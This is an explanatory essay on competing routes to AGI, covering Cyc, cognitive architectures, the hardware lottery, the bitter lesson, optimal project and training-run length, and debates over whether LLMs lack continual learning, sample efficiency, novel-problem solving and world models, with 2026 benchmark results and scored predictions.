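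A logic rich enough to express most of what people say is very slow to reason with, so most builders of symbolic systems use a less expressive but faster one. Cyc's team kept the rich logic and wrote special-purpose reasoning programs for particular kinds of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. They had 20 of these programs by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. They kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until Lenat noticed that more than a million consecutive queries to it had run out of time. Lenat called the prover an "attractive but useless nuisance", and the team quietly turned it off around 2013 without losing anything useful.

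The other difficulty was labour, though Lenat estimated it fairly well. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and at least 1,000 person-years, probably twice that. The project took about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of assertions, but Cyc still hadn't reached the stage Lenat was aiming for, at which it would learn the rest by reading.

Neural networks trained on text pick up a great deal of common sense without anyone writing it down. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) lists machine translation, speech understanding and information retrieval among Cyc's original uses, and credits progress on such tasks largely to neural networks, automated agents and simpler databases of facts. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*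 (2025) reports that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside the company that owns it, and suggests that one reason may have been that the system was closed.

Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes an application that flagged possible insider dealing. It inferred from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other and so presumably knew each other. Cycorp, which develops Cyc, offers it for hospital operations and supply chains. The business outlived most of the expert-systems industry, but Cyc was clearly bypassed as a route to AGI.

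Symbolic reasoning in general has done better than Cyc, and it has uses that don't require anyone to write down all of common sense first. Lenat and Marcus argue that a trustworthy general AI will need both an LLM and a formal reasoner. Something like that combination already exists in mathematics, where LLMs write proofs and a symbolic program such as Lean checks every step. Chaudhri and colleagues make a reasonable case for curated rules in jobs like calculating income tax, where the rules are available and mistakes are expensive.

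### Architectures for a whole mind

While Cyc concentrated on knowledge, other researchers worked on the machinery that would use it, which they call a cognitive architecture. It consists of a fixed set of memories, a procedure for choosing actions, and a way of learning. Somebody then adds knowledge about a particular subject.

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, is the best-known example. On each cycle, Soar compares the current situation with its if-then rules, which propose possible actions and rank them. If the rules favor a single action, Soar takes it. If they don't, Soar works out how to resolve the impasse and stores the solution as a new rule, so that the same impasse won't come up again. This is an elegant account of how slow deliberation becomes habit, but the new rules only condense what Soar could already work out, so the original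 knowledge has to come from elsewhere. When Soar flew simulated military aircraft in the 1990s, it used thousands of rules that people had written. Later versions added other kinds of learning and memory, and Soar is still available as open-source research software, used in work on robots and simulated agents.

AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, can't be run exactly on any computer. The agent considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. Faster chips can't make the full calculation possible, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish running. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others built an approximation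 that considers only a restricted class of simple models and samples possible futures. It learned to play noughts and crosses and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man. Theorists still study AIXI as a limit for other agents to approach.

Ben Goertzel's OpenCog combined many imperfect methods, including logic, evolutionary search and neural networks, on one shared graph of knowledge, in the hope that each method would help when another got stuck. The original system scaled poorly, so its developers started a rewrite called Hyperon and released an early version in 2024. Hyperon stores programs in the same graph as knowledge, which should make it easier for the system to modify its own code. Neither version has demonstrated general abilities close to those of an LLM, so we still don't know whether OpenCog lacked good engineering or whether the methods don't help one another very much.

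### The hardware lottery

Luck with hardware may explain some of these histories. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes how an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, but nobody could manufacture its parts precisely enough, and the idea became workable only with electronics about a century later. Hooker thinks neural networks were delayed in a similar way. Training one consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which an ordinary processor does slowly and a GPU does fast. In 2012 researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

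The same thing may now be happening to other ideas. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which group artificial neurons so that each group represents part of an object and its orientation, and which run inefficiently on current chips. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write in the blog Computer Architecture Today that nobody uses other kinds of hardware because software doesn't support them, and that this support is missing because they have no users.

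They also give the main objection, that deep learning "won fair and square" by producing results on large machines. Compute measurements for the transformer partly support this. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM at equal numbers of calculations, which removes the benefit of running faster on a GPU, and the transformer still did better, by a margin that grew with scale. Some of that margin could be indirect luck, since the modern recipe draws on years of work on GPU-friendly designs. Hooker admits that the general claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different chips.

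Hardware can also change. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence what manufacturers build, and can write algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available. That applies better to the present than to the 1990s, because companies now design chips for AI, whereas GPUs became useful for it largely by accident. An alternative approach could attract some of the money now spent on those chips, but it would first have to look promising on hardware that doesn't suit it.

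### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that make good use of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a subject, and by a large margin, because compute keeps getting cheaper. The compute available hardly changes during one research project, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a decade, available compute grows enormously, but by then the added knowledge has often made the system too complicated to benefit from it.

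Sutton's cases come from several fields. Chess researchers spent years trying to give programs a human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, using learning from self-play as well as search. In a US government speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. The lesson fits Cyc very well, and it also fits Soar during the period when people had to write its rules.

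Critics usually object that the winning methods also contain plenty of human knowledge. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, evaluated positions using thousands of features that its developers had chosen and tuned with help from grandmasters. Convolution, which LeCun's network and AlexNet both used, assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Sutton treats convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still need.

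Later evidence on convolution mostly favours Sutton. In 2020 Google researchers trained a transformer on images, giving it very little built-in knowledge about them. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images and slightly better after training on 300 million. Karpathy's small vision transformer likewise failed to match the 1989 design on a few thousand digits. Built-in knowledge seems to substitute for data and to lose its value as data becomes plentiful.

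That leaves open what happens where data stays scarce. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's history but asks which problems it applies to. Games are a favourable case because a program can easily play itself millions of times. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the idea that scaling is enough and favour combining neural networks with explicit reasoning.

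The bitter lesson is more useful for ruling designs out than for predicting which one will succeed. Someone who fully accepted it in 2014 would have been right to bet against Cyc, but would have had no particular reason to bet on attention. The LSTM was also a general learning method that improved with compute, yet transformers replaced it in language modeling. Evolutionary search can use as much compute as anyone will pay for, but nobody has made it the basis of a leading language model.

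### Forgotten failures and cheap labour

Revived ideas are much easier to remember than dead ones. People often cite neural networks, which were unfashionable but turned out to be right, as a reason to take today's unfashionable approaches seriously. They rarely mention generalized cylinders, an early attempt to recognise objects by describing them as tube-like shapes, which Sutton lists among the discarded methods of computer vision. Nobody has counted how many designs researchers have shelved, so we don't know how likely a comeback is. If five shelved designs have made comebacks, the chance is 50% if researchers shelved ten and 0.5% if they shelved a thousand.

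People also recognize some old designs as precursors only after a similar modern design succeeds. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network in which one part quickly rewrites the weights of another. Thirty years later Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed that the 1991 network is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of the transformer's attention. Hardly anyone would have looked for this connection without the transformer, so a search for old ideas that anticipated modern ones will always make the old literature seem more prophetic than it was.

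Still, the price of engineering labour is now changing quickly. A design that failed only because it needed too many hours of programming or data entry might become practical if AI can do that work.

The clearest attempt so far involves OntoAgent, another cognitive architecture, whose builders spent three decades assembling about 9,000 concepts and 30,000 English word senses by hand. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) gave the LLM Claude 4.5 access to this knowledge and a short text about replacing a fuse on a ship. OntoAgent's language interpreter found six words missing from its lexicon and two used in senses the lexicon didn't cover, and the LLM proposed new entries for them. From the instruction to insert a fuse into a "holder", for example, it inferred that the word meant a container used for holding things. The proposal then had to pass checks against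 the existing concepts. Nirenburg and colleagues hope that LLMs will do for knowledge-based AI what GPUs did for neural networks, and also plan to have them write some of the system's code.

This initial experiment covered only a few sentences, so it provides little evidence about whether the method would work for millions of entries. Others are trying similar things. In a mailing-list exchange with Brickley (2026), a member of a project called Permion said its goals resemble Cyc's, with LLMs and web resources in place of hand-coding. Chaudhri and colleagues say that using LLMs to write down basic knowledge is under-explored.

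Cyc's history is a reason to doubt that more labour would make it work. It received about as much labour as Lenat had expected it to need. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent. AI workers might coordinate better than people, but they would also have to solve the speed problem, which gets worse as they add assertions. A more basic difficulty is that an LLM able to write a reliable encyclopedia of common sense already has most of that common sense. The finished system would therefore probably be an LLM with a very good checking tool, which could be valuable but would not replace the LLM.

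AI labour may do more for ideas that lost the hardware lottery. Someone who wants to test an unusual network on a GPU often has to write specialised low-level code before it runs at a tolerable speed, and few academic groups can spare the months this takes. If AI can write that code in a day, researchers will properly test more of these networks. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg go further and suggest using AI to search for chips and algorithms that work well together.

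### When a later start overtakes an earlier one

A project can also become obsolete while it is still running. Suppose that methods improve at a steady continuous rate *g*, that a project must keep whatever methods it starts with, and that it has to finish at time *T*. If it starts at time *S*, it works at speed e^(*gS*) for a period of *T* − *S*, so

output = e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*).

A project that starts later has better methods but less time to use them. The derivative with respect to *S* is e^(*gS*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1], which is zero when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the best project length is 1/*g*, whatever the finish date. If methods become three times as efficient each year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and the best length is about 11 months.

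| Length of project | Output, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% |
| 6 months | 86% |
| 11 months | 100% |
| 2 years | 66% |
| 3 years | 33% |
| 5 years | 6% |

The same arithmetic applies to a fixed job with no deadline. A job that would take ten years with today's methods would finish soonest if the team did nothing for about 2.2 years and then worked for 11 months. The answer depends heavily on the rate of progress, which researchers disagree about. At Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold a year, the best length for the working period is 27 months, and at tenfold a year it is about 5 months.

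*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applied this reasoning to AI training. A developer who waits gets better chips, better algorithms and probably a bigger budget, and the growth rates add together. The paper's figure for algorithms came from the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest useful run |
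|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

They added the last row in 2026 because a growing budget is a weaker reason to wait if a developer can buy more chips halfway through. That calculation still fixes the algorithm at the start of training, which keeps the limit below a year. Without any algorithmic progress, the same developer could usefully train for 3.6 years.

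Using newer estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, Epoch AI puts the limit on the length of a training run at 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14. Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027. Developers could still scale up after that by using more chips at once, but they could no longer rely on longer runs, which have supplied about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018.

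Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch's researchers, collected 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, within all but the strictest of the limits proposed at the time. But the average run used a GPU model that was about two and a half years old and cost roughly twice as much per calculation as the best available, which makes no sense if developers were timing their starts to get better chips. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that researchers find hardware and software progress too hard to predict. One reply to the paper accepts that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but still expects a limit of about a year to hold. Competition could keep runs within that limit even if no developer calculates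 it.

The assumption that methods stay frozen is more questionable than the assumption about planning. If a project could adopt every improvement as it appeared, starting earlier would always produce more. For example, if methods become three times faster each year for five years, a project that starts at once and never updates produces 5 units of output, where one unit is a year of work at the initial speed. A project that works only for the last 11 months, using the methods available when it starts, produces 81. One that starts at once and updates continuously produces 220, although 140 of those come from the last 11 months.

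Real projects are somewhere in between. A commenter on *The longest training run* noted that developers routinely save partly trained models and can resume from them with a better learning method. EleutherAI's members believed that OpenAI had changed hardware partway through training GPT-4. A new architecture is harder to adopt midway because the trained weights usually don't work in a different network, but the chips, data, tests and staff all carry over.

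Another comment there brings up the Human Genome Project, which shows how an early project and a later one can depend on each other. The public project began in 1990. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to overtake it with a faster method, breaking the whole genome into random fragments and piecing them together by computer. The public project bought faster machines and sped up, and the two announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera had used the public project's data to catch up.

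The waiting calculation treats *g* as independent of the project's own work. That is nearly true for one team but false for a whole field, because methods wouldn't improve if every laboratory waited for better ones. An early project that fails can still supply what a later one needs to succeed, provided that others can see what it did. LeCun's group published its network in enough detail for Karpathy to rebuild most of it 33 years later. By contrast, most of Cyc's knowledge base is still proprietary, and OpenCyc, the public version, contained only a small fraction of it.

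## Whether current methods lack something that AGI needs

More labour would probably not have made Cyc succeed, and critics of LLMs expect more compute to fall short in the same way. They say that LLMs lack continual learning (the ability to learn from experience after deployment and retain it), need far too many examples, fail on problems unlike those in their training, and have no adequate model of the physical world. Results from 2026 have greatly weakened the older version of the claim about novel problems but have hardly affected the claim about the physical world.

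### The survey and the camps

The figure that critics cite most often comes from a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies.

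The question asked about scaling current AI approaches in general, though people often quote the result as a verdict on LLMs. A researcher who expected AGI in 2030 from an LLM with one new kind of memory could honestly have answered "very unlikely", because adding it isn't scaling. The 76% is therefore weak evidence of when these people expected AGI.

Respondents also had at most a few months' experience with reasoning models, the kind behind most of the results below. These are LLMs that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

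*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, sorts the wider argument into three camps. "Scaling maximalists" such as Dario Amodei expect bigger versions of current systems, with help from AI-assisted research, to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates", where the review places Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, think deep learning is a sound foundation that needs significant new work. Their dates for AGI range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" mainly doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly, so they can take either side on whether current methods will reach AGI.

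The border between the first two camps is vague. Maximalists allow for "incremental" improvements to algorithms, and the more moderate paradigm shifters think AGI needs only "targeted" ones. It's hard to say whether o1 is an incremental improvement or a targeted one.

### Continual learning

An LLM's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers freeze them before release. A user can correct a model a hundred times in one conversation without changing any of its weights. Leaving the weights adjustable causes a different problem, catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed more than 35 years ago. The same weights support many skills, so adjusting them for a new skill damages the old ones.

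Developers can limit the damage by mixing old training data with the new, or by adding a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that the extra weights work for small updates but not for large new skills. It also mentions some evidence that larger LLMs may forget more. The basic reason to doubt that scale will help is that a model ten times larger still has frozen weights and may be harder to update safely.

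Dwarkesh Patel did more than anyone to popularise this complaint. In a June 2025 essay, he asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and having the next student play from written notes alone. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) applied the complaint to companies that were paying to train models on particular pieces of software. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

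Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook image-classification problem that would be easy to train for. Patel argued that nobody will build a training process for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task, whereas a new employee just picks these things up.

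Even a very good learner might benefit from learning common skills once, centrally, instead of separately in millions of copies, which makes the dilemma weaker than it looks. Patel accepts this for using web browsers and terminals, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge.

Richard Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* is often quoted by people who favour scaling LLMs, has a more fundamental objection. He told Patel in September 2025 that pretraining teaches a model what a person would say rather than what will happen, so the model has no goal in the world against which experience could correct it. On this view, an agent has to learn from its own experience from the beginning, so adding continual learning to an LLM later would not be enough. Reinforcement learning now gives LLMs goals and a kind of experience, but in a separate phase that ends before release.

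The usual reply is that a model can learn by reading, without changing its weights. It can use anything in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and an agent can also save notes to files and consult them later. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the saxophone comparison leaves out most of what software makes possible: the notes can run to millions of words, the same student can come back in exactly the same state any number of times, and the student can write a program to play the difficult parts.

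Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks human learning on the job may be a lot like reinforcement learning, in that people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking.

Notes are still limited by how much text a model can take in at once. Someone who reads or hears 150 words a minute for a 2,000-hour working year takes in 18 million words, or about 24 million tokens, the fragments of text that LLMs process. The longest context windows in early 2026 held one or two million tokens. Holding the whole year would take a window twelve times as long as the largest of these, which would need 144 times as many attention comparisons. An agent therefore has to choose what to write down. Patel's complaint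 seems strongest here, because much of what an experienced worker knows is what nobody would think to put in a note.

The newest evidence partly favours the defenders of current methods. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, by Ou, describes an Epoch AI test based on the board game Earthborne Rangers. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and they improve almost as much as people do. This refutes the claim that LLM-based agents can't get better with practice. But ten playthroughs of one game are far less experience than a year in a job, and the test doesn't check whether learning new skills makes the models lose old ones.

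Attempts to change the network itself are at an earlier stage. In 2025 Google researchers published Nested Learning, a method in which some weights update quickly in response to new information while others change slowly to preserve what the model already knows. Their demonstration model, HOPE, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less."

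### Learning from few examples

A leading LLM trains on more than ten trillion words, roughly 100,000 times the 100 million or so that a child hears by the age of 13. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and treated this as a fundamental problem. He likened LLMs to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student who practises for only 100 hours and does almost as well will probably have the better career.

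Scaling laws make this argument more precise. The formula that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla experiments in 2022 is

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. A bigger network shrinks the middle term but does nothing to the last one. If *D* is 130 million tokens, about what a 13-year-old has heard, the last term is 2.2, and even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.9. With 15 trillion tokens the last term falls below 0.1.

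According to the formula, then, no increase in model size can make up for missing data. The experiments used billions of tokens, though, so 130 million tokens is well outside their range. The formula also describes one way of training one kind of network. A better learning algorithm would have a different formula, and critics say current methods lack such an algorithm.

Defenders of current methods object to the comparison with a child because evolution shaped the child's brain for hundreds of millions of years. Karpathy has described pretraining as a crude substitute for that process. On this view, the fair comparison begins after pretraining, when an LLM can often pick up a simple task from a handful of examples in its prompt. This reply would be stronger if evolution had passed on a lot of facts, but the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information. Much of what evolution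 gave children must therefore be a good way of learning.

Today's methods can evidently learn more from a small dataset than the big laboratories' practice suggests. Some evidence comes from ARC-AGI-1, a test in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand such puzzles. The run took an hour and a half on a single gaming GPU, and the model solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. The same approach solved only 7% of the harder ARC-AGI-2, though, and Vakde regards sample efficiency as the most important unsolved problem in AI.

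Whether AGI needs to learn as efficiently as humans depends partly on how AGI is defined. If AGI only has to do the work, however it learned to, needing enormous amounts of training data makes it more expensive to build but is a barrier only where too little data exists, as with one laboratory's slides or one company's habits.

### Novel problems

François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence if a system has had unlimited practice at it, and he created the ARC tests to support that argument. He thinks an LLM stores an enormous collection of patterns and applies the ones that fit. In his view, scaling enlarges the collection, but solving a truly new problem requires putting together a new procedure.

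For five years, results on ARC-AGI-1 supported Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger investment, scored about 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more compute per puzzle. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier models could not. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 took a little longer to rise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest, in which entries have to run offline on modest hardware, scored 24.03%, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

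ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all of them. The organisers had written in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that success would require "new AI capabilities", including exploration, planning and memory. A survey of the field, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), took the poor results of LLMs on interactive tasks as a sign of "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". These were the scores over the following months:

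| Date | Models | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | below 1% | no result |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the higher score to the adapted setup's harness, the software surrounding the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued the opposite, blaming the standard setup for the low scores of the earlier GPT-5.6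 Sol.

I think most readers would find OpenAI's argument stronger, since a person playing the games doesn't forget every thought after each move.

ARC Prize's description of the adapted setup mentions memory but nothing about the games. Even without that setup, the score rose from below 1% to 70.3% in eight months. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. In the adapted setup, where it could keep its earlier thoughts, it scored over 98% at both levels, so thinking harder about each move made almost no difference.

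GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is the best evidence so far that a trained LLM can learn something new from little experience. Learning the games doesn't require a proprietary model from a well-funded lab. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open LLM that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one GPU and nine hours. The agent tested guesses about each game's rules and recorded in files which ones it had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games.

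The games still test only a narrow kind of novelty. They use only basic concepts that everyone shares, and they all have the same format, so a developer can generate thousands of similar games for a model to practice on. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that earlier versions of the test had become vulnerable in this way as training data began to target them. A model that masters an unfamiliar puzzle game may still do badly on a problem whose format is also unfamiliar.

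Marcus has argued for years that neural networks fail outside their training distribution and need explicit symbols to reason reliably. GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, which Marcus (2026) called "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. This supports his view that symbols help, but it fits less well with the idea that engineers must build the symbolic part separately, unless OpenAI did so without saying. Marcus notes that little is known about how the system works, and he considers its robustness the key question.

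Mathematics provides a harder test of novelty, because a model can't copy the proof of an open problem from its training data. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Three years earlier, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI has also settled hundreds of other important questions, often by connecting ideas from distant fields.

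These results refute the claim that LLMs only repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence about whether LLMs can do open-ended work, because people had already posed the problems and a computer can check a proof. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry."

### The physical world

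LeCun's main criticism of LLMs is that they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and how one's own actions would change it. He thinks text is a poor source for learning one. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying about two megabytes a second. The child has therefore taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, comparable to all the text used to train a leading LLM, and most of the information in it is never written down.

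The comparison exaggerates how much a child learns from vision, because successive moments look nearly the same, and children born blind still grow up with a good understanding of the world. It also isn't an argument against transformers, which can train on video as well as text.

LeCun has a second argument, about planning. If a model has a probability *e* of making an irrecoverable mistake at each token, and mistakes are independent, then it gets through *n* tokens correctly with probability

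(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. More scale would lower the error rate, but at any fixed rate above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain an error.

LeCun's formula is weak because it assumes that errors are irrecoverable. If a model corrects 99.9% of its mistakes, an error rate of one in a thousand tokens falls to one in a million, and a 10,000-token answer is right 99% of the time. Reasoning models do correct themselves, and a proof checker catches the errors they miss. The long proofs of 2026 would have been practically impossible if the formula applied to them. It may apply better to robots, because some physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

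His proposed replacement is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts every pixel of the next video frame wastes computation on details such as the movement of individual leaves. JEPA instead predicts an abstract summary of the missing part. In 2025 Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, with success rates of roughly 65% to 80%. That is promising for learning from little robot data, but the system is still far from being able to do housework. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers, so even this alternative would keep part of the present approach.

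Patel's 2025 argument about robots supports LeCun's diagnosis. After very little practice, people can do useful work with existing robots by remote control. The hardware must therefore be good enough, and the robots lack an algorithm that learns as well as the human operator does. Without one, developers had to collect recordings from a thousand different homes to teach robots to fold laundry.

The ARC and mathematics results don't bear directly on this. A grid game gives the model a clean description of its world, with no friction or awkward camera angles. Robots may also matter less for some definitions of AGI than for others, since much cognitive work is done entirely on a computer. Someone whose definition requires only that work could accept everything LeCun says about the physical world and still expect AGI soon.

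### What counts as the current approach

Much of this argument depends on what "current" meant when someone used it. In 2022, before reasoning models and useful agents existed, LeCun set out his case and Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". If "the current approach" means pretraining ever larger networks on text, the critics were largely right. GPT-4o's score of 5% on ARC-AGI-1 is good evidence of this, and developers stopped relying on pretraining alone in 2024.

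The critics look much less prescient under the broader meaning used here, which includes reinforcement learning. Reasoning training supplied a missing part while keeping the transformer and the pretrained weights, and it relied on reinforcement learning, which is older than either. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, predicted in reply to Patel's June 2025 essay that continual learning might likewise be a limitation only until somebody finds a trick.

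Defining "current methods" even more broadly, as any system that contains an LLM, would be useless, because a completely new kind of AI that called an LLM to translate letters would then count as a success for current methods.

Agents make the boundary harder to draw because some of their abilities come from ordinary software around the network. A forecast of when AGI will arrive should consider the whole system, including its notes and tools. Finding out whether the network itself lacks something requires testing it without them, and the 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores suggests that the network lacks memory.

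Continual learning could make it even harder to tell a new approach from the current one. If developers achieve it by retraining a model every night on the day's work, most people will call that the current approach. If they achieve it by having some weights change quickly and others slowly, as in Nested Learning, LeCun and Amodei could both reasonably claim to have been right. Others expect a clearer change. The researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, thinks a more brain-like design will replace LLMs.

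### How the dated predictions are doing

Some participants in this dispute have made predictions specific enough to check:

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A quarter of experts, 2025: at most a 30% chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | It happened in September 2026 |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic: continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Clear progress, but not solved |
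| Marcus, end of 2024: AI won't manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | None done by September 2026, as far as Marcus knew |
| LeCun, January 2025: the LLM paradigm has three to five years left | Open until January 2030; leading systems are still LLMs |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2025: even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Patel, June 2025: even odds of the same by 2032 | Open, though Patel now expects faster progress |

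The first row comes from a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite. Another quarter of the experts in that survey gave at least an 81% chance. Those experts forecast better, but hardly any of them can have expected it within about a year.

LeCun made his forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He added that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. The earliest date in his range is January 2028, so it's too soon to call him wrong. His forecast is also compatible with LLMs reaching AGI first and something better replacing them afterwards.

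Marcus made his bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The bet's tasks include learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours and writing Pulitzer-quality books. The first task looks much closer after ARC-AGI-3. AI researcher Ege Erdil, usually a cautious forecaster, expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store during 2027. He also expects robots to do simple jobs like folding laundry at about human speed by then (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

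Most of the predictions resolved so far are about problems with checkable answers. These predictions are the easiest to score, but the abilities they concern are also the easiest to train, because a developer can automatically reward a model for correct answers. Early results are therefore likely to make current methods look better than they are at work in general.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel's own timelines have shortened considerably. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In December 2025, he expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He expected AGI, which he defined as AI that could automate 95% of knowledge work, in the next decade or two. By November 2026, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

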